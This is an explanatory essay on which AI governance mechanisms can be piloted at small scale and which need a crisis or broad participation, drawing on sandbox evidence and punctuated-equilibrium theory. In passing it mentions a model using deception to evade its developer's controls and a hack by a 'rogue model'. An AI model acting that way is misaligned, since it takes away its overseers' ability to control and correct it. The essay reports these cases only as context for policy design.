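# Which AI governance mechanisms can be piloted incrementally and which require a crisis

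## The proposals and the two routes to adopting them

AI governance covers the laws, standards and institutions that societies use to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Much of the current debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers usually identify them by how much computation they use to train a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

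Proposals for governing these companies differ in whether anyone can try them on a small scale first. A few companies could begin reporting accidents next month, but an international limit on AI development may achieve little until nearly every country with the necessary chips has joined. Many people expect such a limit to pass only after a disaster. People therefore commonly describe two routes to adoption, in which a mechanism either starts small and expands or is adopted in full after a crisis.

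### What the proposals would do

Reporting and audits are the lightest of the main proposals. An incident-reporting rule requires developers to tell a regulator when something goes dangerously wrong with a model, and an audit has an outsider check a developer's safety work. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act requires transparency reports and incident reports from every frontier developer. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, undergo an annual independent audit and register. Legislators do not yet agree on what counts as an incident. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, found that a federal draft drops the requirement in state laws that actual harm occur, but also leaves out cases in which a model uses deception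 to evade its developer's controls.

Licensing goes further by barring developers from training or releasing a model without prior government approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers three points at which a government could require approval: training, release of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone with enough hardware run a copy), and access through an API (the channel by which customers' software sends requests to the developer's servers). The paper's precedents are the US agencies that certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

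Compute tracking means monitoring who holds the specialized chips used in very large numbers to train frontier models, where the chips are and what their owners use them for. The duties would fall mainly on chip makers, cloud companies and data center owners. One motive for tracking is to detect chip smuggling. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, about the diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion, and Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on an earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped there. A tracking scheme would give officials their own record to check against a seller's count.

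States would be the members of an international AI agency. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, employs technical experts and gives rival governments a place to negotiate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pairs an AI version of that agency with an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons. Developers would deal with the agency through its inspectors or through national regulators applying its standards.

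An agreed limit would commit governments to stopping their developers from crossing a set line, such as a size of training run, a level of capability or a rate of progress. In the US, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Both proposals would bind only companies within reach of US law. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they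 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

### What counts as a pilot

A pilot is a trial of a rule or institution that is limited in time or coverage, measures something, and ends in a decision to extend, change or drop it. Suppose five developers agree to report incidents to a government office for one year. The office counts the reports, the staff hours they take and the hazards it would otherwise have missed. At the end of the year it publishes the figures, and the legislature decides whether to make reporting compulsory.

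People often call a weak permanent rule a pilot. In July 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary promises, including to have internal and external testers attack new models to find dangerous flaws. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records that the companies intended the promises to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force, but nobody set a date for judging whether they had worked. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the newest American arrangement, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, but the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the end of January, which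 would check whether each company kept its word but not whether the audits catch anything. The White House could turn the pledge into a pilot fairly easily by adding a finishing date, a published measure of what the auditors found and a date for deciding what comes next.

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised exemption for chosen firms. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016 so that companies could try new financial products on real customers under its supervision. A sandbox tests a product while exempting the firm from a rule, whereas a pilot tests the rule itself and usually gives the firm an added duty. A good sandbox result is therefore evidence that a product can do without some existing requirement, but poor evidence that a new requirement would work. Firms apply to sandboxes because they want the exemption, but they need some other reason to volunteer for a pilot that requires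 extra reporting.

Pilots appeal to policymakers because of what the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI calls the "evidence dilemma". Measures adopted early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared if capabilities advance suddenly. In response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends policies that generate evidence as they operate, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reports of harm after a model's release. A pilot similarly generates evidence about the policy being tested, and it sets a date for acting on that evidence.

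A small pilot cannot fully test some mechanisms. Two governments could practice inspecting each other's data centers and learn whether their inspectors can count chips accurately, but not whether a worldwide limit would hold, because developers in other countries would carry on as before. Such an exercise is a rehearsal, meaning a trial that tests a mechanism's procedure but cannot show its full effect, because that effect depends on wide participation.

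### Crises and policy windows

Here, a crisis is an event that causes or plainly threatens large harm and dominates political attention for a time. Writers on AI also call an event a "warning shot" if it falls short of catastrophe but makes a greater future danger believable. Such events prompt proposals. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that a bill to let the US government shut down or restrict risky AI models appeared in the House in July 2026 after a hack by a rogue model.

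The standard account of how an event turns into policy comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon described three largely independent streams. The problem stream holds the issues competing for policymakers' attention, the policy stream holds the ideas and solutions that officials, researchers and advocates have worked out, and the politics stream holds factors such as the national mood. A policy window is a short period in which a recognized problem, a ready proposal and favorable politics coincide, so that large change can pass. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, stress that somebody has to join the streams. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs, who invest time, energy and resources in a favored solution and persuade others that it answers the current problem. Because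 the streams are largely independent, solutions often exist before the problem that leads to their adoption, so a window tends to favor proposals that are already developed.

The release of ChatGPT shows how the streams work. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and it reached about 100 million users within two months. This changed the problem stream at once because legislators could now try a technology that had seemed remote, though the release was not a crisis in the sense above, since it caused no large harm. Proposals were also available. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that OpenAI itself called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, and that the European Union hurried to modify its draft AI Act to cover generative models. The politics were briefly favorable too, and in November 2023 governments gathered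 at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.

Most of the measures adopted during the policy window placed little burden on developers. Several countries set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test and study advanced models. The Bletchley summit produced a declaration without legal force, and no binding international agreement on the dangers of frontier models followed. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety assessments and third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The major exception is the EU's AI Act, which legislators already had in draft when attention to AI increased.

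In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) concludes that the window was too small for safety advocates' ambitions. Rules about technology that does not exist yet have immediate drawbacks but delayed benefits, so they attract opponents faster than supporters. Founding an institute provokes much less resistance. Leicht concedes that the argument weakens if dangerous capabilities arrive in sudden jumps without big warning shots, because advocates would then have had no better moment to wait for.

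Kingdon's framework has limits as a guide to action. He built it to explain how issues reach the agenda, and later scholars extended it to decisions and implementation. DeLeo and colleagues repeat an earlier review's complaint that analysts use the same terms but define them differently. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, argues that the framework deals with ambiguity, where people read the same problem in different ways, but neglects deep uncertainty. Frontier AI looks like a case of deep uncertainty, where lawyers can have a proposal drafted and ready while nobody knows whether it would work.

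In September 2026, AI regulation had attention and drafted proposals, but it did not yet have the political support to pass. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The same day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three AI bills in Congress, none with a timetable for a vote.

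Politicians also use "window" more loosely, to mean the time left to act. Representative Scott Peters warned in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that the "window to get AI policy right is closing". Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point with the early internet, which was designed for a small community of trusted users. The security flaws of that design became locked in as the network spread. This kind of window closes as a technology becomes harder to change, even if public attention never fades, so waiting for a crisis can mean missing it.

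### Four options instead of two

The choice between a pilot and a crisis conflates whether a small trial can show that a mechanism works with how much political resistance the mechanism faces. A licensing office might test its review procedure on two willing developers, and there might still be too few votes to make licenses compulsory. California and New York passed safety-reporting laws for frontier developers without a prior pilot or disaster. Punctuated equilibrium, the theory that policy stays nearly still for long periods and then changes in large jumps, does not imply that every jump requires a catastrophe, and the response to ChatGPT suggests that some do not.

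Someone with a proposal has four options. They can pilot it, if a limited trial would show its effect. They can rehearse it, if only its procedure can be tested. They can try to pass all of it without waiting for a crisis, accepting that the evidence will come afterwards. Or they can draft it fully and keep it ready for a crisis.

One mechanism may call for several of these at once, because most mechanisms have several parts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* outlines a path where companies first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit risk assessments, and may eventually need approval before they start. A government could pilot the notification requirement this year while its lawyers draft the approval rule for a time when it might pass. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt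 a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

There are roughly four views on where to put the effort. Gradualists would start with light duties and add heavier ones as experience justifies them. Others, including Leicht, would use the quiet periods to build institutions whose recommendations will carry weight when the next policy window opens. The organizations behind a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), want binding standards and mandatory independent audits now, before any catastrophe. Some people distrust rules that legislators write in a panic, because they expect them to be tailored to the last accident and to stay in force long after the fear has passed.

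## Testing whether a mechanism works at small scale

Whether to pilot a mechanism or only rehearse it depends on what a trial with a few participants could reveal. Six questions are enough to decide most cases, and they are best asked in order because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant.

The first thing to check is whether a mechanism still does some good when only some people or companies follow it. Seat belts do, since wearing one makes a driver safer whether or not other drivers wear theirs. A rule that makes developers search their models for dangerous flaws probably does too, because every flaw one company fixes reduces the total. An agreement to keep a dangerous technique secret does not, because a single member can undo the others' restraint by publishing it.

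Leakage is the movement of a regulated activity to companies or countries that the rule does not cover. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that differences between national sandboxes could lead developers to "play sandbox arbitrage". The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* describes "jurisdiction hopping" by firms seeking the most permissive regulator. Neither paper measures how often this happens. A short trial will tend to understate leakage, because a company may put up with an inconvenient rule for a year but move its work abroad once the rule is permanent.

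A trial may not produce an answer before the technology has changed. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that the European Commission first proposed AI sandboxes in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Every EU country now has until August 2027 to have one running. A slow trial also uses up the time in which the technology is still easy to change, a problem that Ahern discusses as the Collingridge dilemma.

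The fourth question is whether the government can undo the trial, since dropping the rule at the end has to be a real option. A reporting duty can lapse with few lasting effects. If a rule forced a company to publish its model's weights, repealing it would not undo the release, because other people would keep their copies.

A trial also needs legal authority or the companies' consent. A regulator may have no power to impose requirements on two companies but not their rivals, and the OECD notes that regulatory experiments must respect constitutional norms, including equal treatment. Consent avoids the legal problem, but the trial then includes only volunteers, who may not be typical of the industry.

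The last question is whether the pilot includes the companies whose conduct the full rule is meant to change. The EU's draft sandbox rules give small firms priority and free access, and let authorities recover costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. This is a reasonable way to help start-ups, but regulators would learn little from it about how frontier developers respond to a rule.

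### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose five frontier developers each have a 2% chance of a serious accident in any year, and the accidents are independent. The chance that all five avoid an accident that year is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one.

Now suppose a rule halves the risk at any developer it covers. The chance of at least one accident falls to 7.8% if the rule covers two developers and to 4.9% if it covers all five. Covering two of the five therefore delivers about two-fifths of the full benefit, so a pilot would measure a smaller version of the same effect.

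Leakage can reduce, cancel, or reverse the rule's benefit. Suppose the two covered developers halve their risk by giving up their most dangerous projects, and the other three take those projects on. Each of the three then has a 2.67% chance of an accident, and the overall chance returns to 9.6%, the same as with no rule. If only half of the risk moves, the overall chance is 8.7%. If all of the work moves and becomes twice as dangerous because the three are less careful, the overall chance rises to 11.5%.

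A third kind of rule has no effect until everyone joins. Under the secrecy agreement, for example, the chance of an accident stays at 9.6% with one to four members and drops to 4.9% when the fifth joins.

| Developers covered | Each covered developer halves its risk | The avoided risk all moves to uncovered developers | No effect until all five join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 8.7% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
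| 2 | 7.8% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The last two columns are almost identical, but a pilot would mislead an evaluator in opposite ways in the two cases. If the risk leaks to the uncovered developers, the two covered developers do become safer, and an evaluator who looked only at them would report a success. If the rule works only when it covers all five developers, the evaluator would see no change and might recommend dropping a rule that would have worked. Monitoring the three uncovered developers as well would correct the first error, but better measurement cannot correct the second because the effect does not exist until the fifth developer joins.

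Even in the favorable case, counting accidents in a small pilot would not show whether the rule works. If the rule cuts each developer's yearly risk of an accident from 2% to 1%, two developers have a 98% chance of getting through a year without one, compared with 96% if the rule does nothing, so a year without accidents is almost no evidence. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection) would take about 2,300 developer-years with the rule and as many without it. A pilot therefore has to measure something that happens more often than the accidents the rule is meant to prevent.

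### Three classes of mechanism

Mechanisms fall into three classes. A government can pilot a mechanism if covering only some companies brings some of the benefit, most of that benefit remains when activity shifts to companies the rule doesn't cover, and the government can withdraw the rule afterwards.

If a rule does nothing until everyone joins, or if nearly all the risk shifts to non-participants until then, a government can only rehearse the rule's procedure, and only if a few participants are enough to run it. A rehearsal can still be useful because it can show, before a hundred countries sign up, that inspectors cannot do their job.

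Some mechanisms cannot be tested with fewer participants or for a limited period. A country cannot test driving on the other side of the road by switching a tenth of its drivers. A plan to place all frontier training in one exclusive laboratory has the same difficulty, because the laboratory is not exclusive while any other developer is still training models. An irreversible step, such as the forced publication of weights, cannot be tried temporarily. Evidence about these mechanisms has to come from analysis, simulation or comparable cases.

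The questions about speed, legal authority and participation determine whether a particular trial is worth running now, but they don't affect the mechanism's class. The trial's designers can often fix a problem in one of these areas, for example by choosing a faster measure or getting the legislature to grant the missing power. Whether legislators would ever vote for the full mechanism is a separate matter.

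### Designing the pilot

Suppose a government wants to know whether outside testers should examine frontier models before release. A pilot lasting a few months could show whether the testers find serious flaws that the developer's own staff missed, and how many hours of work each flaw takes. Whether outside testing makes AI safer is too broad a question for a pilot to answer.

Before the testers start, each developer submits a sealed list of the flaws it already knows about, and the evaluators compare that list with what the testers find. The government could also have two developers, chosen at random, start in January and the other three start in July. For those six months, the later group would show what happens without the rule. With only five companies, one unusual case could still skew the result. Every company would eventually have the same duty, which should weaken complaints about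 unequal treatment.

The length of a trial is a compromise between gathering enough cases and finishing while the results are still useful. It may be better to define it by releases rather than months, so that the trial ends once each developer has put two models through it, with a final date in case a developer holds back a release.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This keeps a trial from becoming permanent by default, but it also helps opponents of the rule, who can end it by stalling the evaluation. The law can reduce that advantage by requiring the evaluators to report some months before the rule expires and requiring the data to be published even if the report is late.

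The decision rule matters most, and the government should write it down before the trial begins. In this example, the government might extend the duty to all developers if the testers find at least five serious flaws missing from the sealed lists, drop it if they find none, and redesign it if they find one to four. The exact threshold is debatable, but if nobody sets one, supporters and opponents will each interpret the result in their own favor. The people who ran the trial should not be the ones who apply the rule.

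Much of this agrees with advice on sandboxes. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto et al., 2025) cites OECD guidance that calls for clear entry and exit criteria, safeguards fixed in advance and continuous data collection. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026) adds that regulators should keep negative results, report evidence in comparable forms and have an established route by which findings can change the rules. This last requirement is the easiest to forget, but without it a pilot can produce a clear answer and change nothing because no official was responsible for acting on it.

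### What regulatory sandboxes have shown

The largest body of experience with regulatory trials comes from sandboxes. They test products rather than rules, so they provide indirect evidence about piloting a new duty, but their organizers face the same problems as those running a pilot in choosing participants, finding staff and acting on results.

Ahern credits the idea to Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modeled it on clinical trials of medicines. The first sandbox was less rigorous than a good drug trial, which assigns patients to treatment at random and keeps an untreated group. Britain's financial regulator chose the firms from those that applied. More than fifty countries have since introduced sandboxes of their own.

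*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence of an effect. It uses the staggered introduction of the British sandbox to estimate how joining affected firms. Firms raised 15% more capital after entry, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and took out more patents.

It is less clear why. The supervised test may have reduced investors' uncertainty, or investors may have taken the regulator's choice of a firm as a sign of approval. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, notes that the study does not rule out the second explanation. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) quote interviews by the consultancy Deloitte in which firms said that acceptance itself had raised their credibility with investors and customers. If so, part of the benefit would shrink as the sandbox grew,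 because acceptance would distinguish a firm less as more firms were accepted.

Allen's larger complaint is that all of this concerns the participating firms. After ten years there was still no good evidence on whether sandboxes had improved regulation or benefited the public. The British regulator's 2017 review of its own sandbox listed four successes, three of which mainly helped the innovators. Ahern reports mixed findings from policymakers on whether sandboxes increased competition. The World Bank's *Four years and counting* found little evidence that sandboxes designed to widen access to financial services had done so better than other sandboxes. *Is There Enough Sand in the Sandbox?* (2025) concludes that nobody had made a genuine effort to evaluate how well sandboxes work, even as the EU prepared to use them for AI.

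Researchers disagree on how many financial sandboxes there are in Europe. *Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026) counts them in 11 of 30 European jurisdictions, while Ahern lists them in about 70% of EU member states. The gap seems to arise largely because regulators also use the word "sandbox" for advice services and legal exemptions that involve no live testing.

Cross-border trials have gone worse. In October 2020 an international network of financial regulators invited firms to test products in several countries at once. Each applicant had to satisfy the entry rules of every country where it wanted to operate. Allen records that of the 38 firms that applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing, and that the network has not run a second round. A trial of AI rules across several countries would probably see similar attrition.

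The EU AI Act required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with others. Spain opened one in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. Marcelin reports that as of August 2025 five other countries were building theirs, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans. When EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to move the deadline to August 2027, Spain's was still the only one in operation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). An EU-funded project also offered trial sandboxes between October 2025 and June 2026. It had room for up to 90 use cases, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator.

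Some of the delay comes from late technical standards, which would help a company in an AI sandbox determine whether its system meets the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards for high-risk AI by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The first group of rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, so a country that only just meets the new sandbox deadline will have four months of sandbox experience before then.

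AI sandboxes have produced a few useful results. The Spanish authority used what it learned to publish compliance guidelines in December 2025. In Singapore, a pilot matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 companies that were using AI, and one pair discovered that a chatbot gave away confidential information in Mandarin, although it handled English questions safely. Singapore has since opened a standing program based on that pilot. Turning results into changes in the law is harder. The OECD says this remains a challenge even in South Korea, which has long experience with regulatory experiments.

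On 4 December 2026 EU governments agreed common principles for sandboxes in every field, not only AI. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), the principles include procedures to stop a harmful trial and guidance on collecting results, and they encourage joint guidance on how to evaluate a sandbox. This call for evaluation guidance comes ten years after the first sandbox opened. The principles are not binding, as Divissenko (2026) noted in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* when the Commission proposed them.

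### How pilots mislead

A badly designed pilot can be worse than none, because it makes people confident in conclusions that do not hold for the full rule. The most familiar problem is that volunteers are unusually willing to comply. Allen finds that the firms in financial sandboxes were not representative, which limits what regulators could learn from them. In the five-developer example, suppose the two volunteers apply the rule fully and halve their risk, while the other three do the minimum when compelled and cut theirs by a tenth. A forecast based on the pilot would put the yearly chance of an accident under full coverage at 4.9%, but the actual chance would be 7.2%, so the rule would deliver only about half the forecast benefit.

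AI sandboxes may struggle to attract even willing companies. Ahern explains that under the AI Act, a sandbox cannot relax the legal rules for participants, and a company that completes one gets no presumption that its product complies. Without those incentives, the most likely applicants are firms that want free advice. These are probably the firms least sure of the law, and they may have little in common with large developers that employ their own lawyers.

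Staff and attention do not scale either. A regulator can assign its best people to two companies and answer every question within a day, but it may have no such people left for the twentieth company. Ahern describes sandboxes as highly resource-intensive and of direct help only to the few companies selected, and Allen notes that their running costs surprised many of the governments that adopted them. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's unit for evaluating frontier models had 36 staff in July 2026, days before the EU gained the power to demand access to those models. Regulators should record the staff hours spent on each company in a pilot and use them to estimate the hours needed for the full scheme before anyone recommends extending it. Regulators who work beside a firm for months may also come to see its problems as their own,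 and Allen considers sandboxes highly conducive to this kind of capture.

Some trials never end. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the AI Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation" and argues that this makes the regulatory environment less stable. Officials have little reason to close a trial that has gone well enough, especially if closing it means making a difficult decision. A sunset clause helps, though legislatures can renew a trial out of habit.

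Opponents can also use a trial to delay a binding rule. A company that would find the rule expensive benefits from each year of delay, and volunteering for a trial is an easy way to gain time. Its motive is hard to prove, because a sincere volunteer would behave in much the same way. One check is to ask the company to accept the decision rule before the trial begins. A stronger safeguard is for the legislature to pass the binding rule first, so that it takes effect on a set date even if nobody acts, though a bad trial result can postpone it. A World Bank publication describes sandboxes as useful in the right setting but warns that they do not replace permanent regulation.

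### The experimentalist reply

Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, who developed the theory of experimentalist governance largely from studying how the EU makes policy, would reject part of this criticism. They argue that when nobody knows in advance what will work, governments should keep revising a rule rather than fix it permanently after one trial. Under their approach, governments agree on broad goals and provisional measures of progress, and leave national or local bodies free to pursue those goals in their own ways. In return, each body must report its results and defend them against the results of others that tried something different. The participants then revise the goals, measures and methods, and repeat the process.

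On this view, a trial that never ends is a problem only if nobody has to learn from it. The methods stay provisional, but companies and governments must report and justify themselves, so they cannot use the experiment to avoid acting. Sabel and Zeitlin also describe penalty defaults, which are rules unattractive enough that the parties would rather cooperate than have regulators impose them. Such rules give even a company that volunteered in order to delay a reason to cooperate.

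In *MARLA*, Buscemi and colleagues observe that the AI Act resembles this model, with its sandboxes, incident reports, market surveillance and monitoring of products after sale, but lacks a common framework to connect the parts. The method also depends on comparing different attempts at the same problem. The 27 member states should supply plenty of these, but so far there is only one working sandbox and nothing to compare it with.

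The reply is persuasive for mechanisms that a government can pilot. It is less persuasive for those that have no effect until everyone joins, because early participants could compare only their procedures. It also depends on mistakes being frequent and small enough to learn from. In the five-developer example, a serious accident would happen about once in ten years even with no rule, and one could be too many. Reviewers would have to learn from near misses, which they can do only if developers disclose them.

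## Judging how much political resistance a mechanism must overcome

Even after a successful trial, the companies that would bear a rule's cost may oppose it, and their allies in the legislature may be able to stop it. The second test is therefore how much resistance a mechanism must overcome to take effect.

For a long time, the standard view, called incrementalism, was that policy changes in small steps. *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (Lindblom, 1959) starts with an administrator who tries to rank every value and compare every option for dealing with inflation. Real administrators don't have time to do this. They usually consider only options that differ slightly from current policy, according to the summary of Lindblom's view in Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*.

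Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones challenged it in the early 1990s with the theory of punctuated equilibrium. Shockley's *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change* (2017) traces the idea to paleontology, where Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had argued that most species appear abruptly in the fossil record and then barely change. Baumgartner and Jones found a similar pattern in American policy, with long periods of little change and occasional large jumps.

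### How steady pressure produces a jump

The process begins with limited attention. Officials receive far more information than they can use, so they follow a few indicators and neglect the rest. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) gives the example of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Policymakers had plenty of information pointing to problems there but treated it as irrelevant until the photographs came out.

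Once officials notice a problem, they still have to agree on what to do. Institutional friction is the difficulty that rules and veto points add to reaching a decision. A US federal bill normally needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, and opponents can fight it at each stage. They may let a minor change pass because stopping it isn't worth the effort, but they will mobilize against a major one.

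While opponents block action, the unmet need accumulates. Suppose a problem grows by one unit a year and a legislature acts only when the backlog reaches ten units. The legislature does nothing for nine years and then makes a change of ten units. The problem grew no faster in the tenth year than in the other nine, so a historian would find no single event that caused the reform.

American pensions followed roughly this course. Congress amended the Social Security Act substantially in 1939 but made only two very minor adjustments in the next decade. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) reports that Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both urged reform, committees held hearings, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Expansion would even have brought in money at first, since most new contributors would not retire for years. Nothing substantial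 passed until August 1950, when Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77% and covered many more people.

### Measuring the jumps

Researchers measure how unevenly change arrives with a statistic called kurtosis. If X is the change in each year, μ is the average change and n is the number of years, then

k = [Σ(X − μ)⁴ / n] ÷ [Σ(X − μ)² / n]²

Kurtosis raises deviations from the average to the fourth power, which gives great weight to extreme years. A normal distribution, the bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. A higher value usually means most years are very close to the average and a few are very far from it.

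The legislature that waits for a backlog of ten has a ten-year record of nine zeros and one 10. The average is 1, so the deviations are −1 nine times and 9 once. The average fourth power of the deviations is (9 + 6,561) / 10, or 657, and the average square is (9 + 81) / 10, or 9. Dividing 657 by 9² gives a kurtosis of about 8.1. A legislature that acts whenever the backlog reaches two would alternate between 0 and 2, so all its deviations would be 1 or −1 and its kurtosis would be 1.0. Both legislatures make ten units of change in ten years, so the difference in kurtosis reflects only how the change arrives. Kurtosis rises as jumps become rarer, and a single jump in 30 years gives about 28.

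Jones and his co-authors applied the measure to 15 American data sets containing 305,486 observations. They ranked institutions by how hard it is to reach a decision in them and predicted that kurtosis would be higher where decisions are harder to reach. As predicted, average kurtosis rose from 6.4 for elections, markets and news coverage to 22.8 for policy processes such as hearings and lawmaking, and 72.4 for budgets.

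*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) extended the work to 32 series from the United States, Denmark and Belgium, none of which was normally distributed. It also used L-kurtosis, a version of the measure that is less sensitive to a single extreme value. A normal distribution has an L-kurtosis of about 0.12.

| Type of decision | US kurtosis (2003) | US L-kurtosis (2009) | Danish L-kurtosis (2009) | Belgian L-kurtosis (2009) |
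|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 3.7 to 5.9 | 0.22 to 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Hearings or parliamentary questions | 28.4 to 29.3 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Executive orders | 9.8 | 0.25 | no data | 0.32 |
| Laws | 23.8 | 0.25 | 0.26 (bills and government reports) | 0.29 |
| Budgets | 59.6 to 85.3 | 0.48 to 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.49 | 0.64 |

Budgets differ clearly from the other categories in all three countries, but the evidence for finer distinctions is weaker. American laws look much more uneven than executive orders when measured by ordinary kurtosis, but the two have the same L-kurtosis. Hearings score higher than laws on both measures, although holding a hearing is far easier than passing a law. When Jones and colleagues instead fitted curves to the large increases, they found the order they expected, with laws the most punctuated, followed by executive orders and then hearings.

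A comparison of executive orders also fits the theory. Belgian orders, which the whole cabinet adopts, have higher L-kurtosis than American orders, which need only one signature. But the Belgian figures cover only ten yearly changes, so they are weak evidence.

The larger limitation for anyone planning AI rules is that the figures for laws track only how many Congress or parliament passed on each topic from year to year, so a narrow technical amendment counts as much as a landmark act. The figures show that legislatures shift their attention abruptly, but they don't directly show that strict rules arrive more abruptly than mild ones.

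### Jumps without disasters

Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts that policy will jump even without a catastrophe, so it isn't in itself a reason to wait for one. Jones and Baumgartner tested this prediction with a computer simulation of a million periods. In each period, the simulated government received a signal drawn from a normal distribution. It responded fully if the pressure exceeded a threshold and only partly if it did not, and the unanswered part carried over to the next period. Whenever this friction was appreciable, the government's output came in jumps. Without friction, the kurtosis of the output fell to 3, the value for a normal distribution.

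The Social Security law of 1950 did not follow a disaster either. Truman signed it two months after the Korean War began, but both houses had passed versions of the bill before the war. Wars are also not the main explanation for the pattern in budgets. *A Punctuated Equilibrium in French Budgeting Processes* examined French state spending since 1820 and found a distribution very similar to the American one. Baumgartner and colleagues report that the pattern was nearly as strong when they excluded years of war and foreign occupation, although the wars did add to the extremes.

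A change of government isn't necessary either. The same researchers cite a study of the Queen's speech, in which a British government sets out its plans for the year. Only six of the 27 largest shifts in priorities came in a new government's first year.

Sometimes a policy changes because the people who run it come to think differently. *Discrediting the Status Quo* (Baumgartner, 2012) describes how the antitrust division of the US Justice Department began hiring more economists in the early 1970s. By President Reagan's first term, they were senior enough to change policy significantly, with help from his appointees. American divorce law changed in the 1960s and 1970s as professional norms shifted, with little public debate and no single event prompting it. In both cases the old policy had lost its intellectual support. A disaster can have the same effect much faster, but Baumgartner warns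 that discredited officials often stay in charge when no credible replacement is ready.

### What else could explain the pattern

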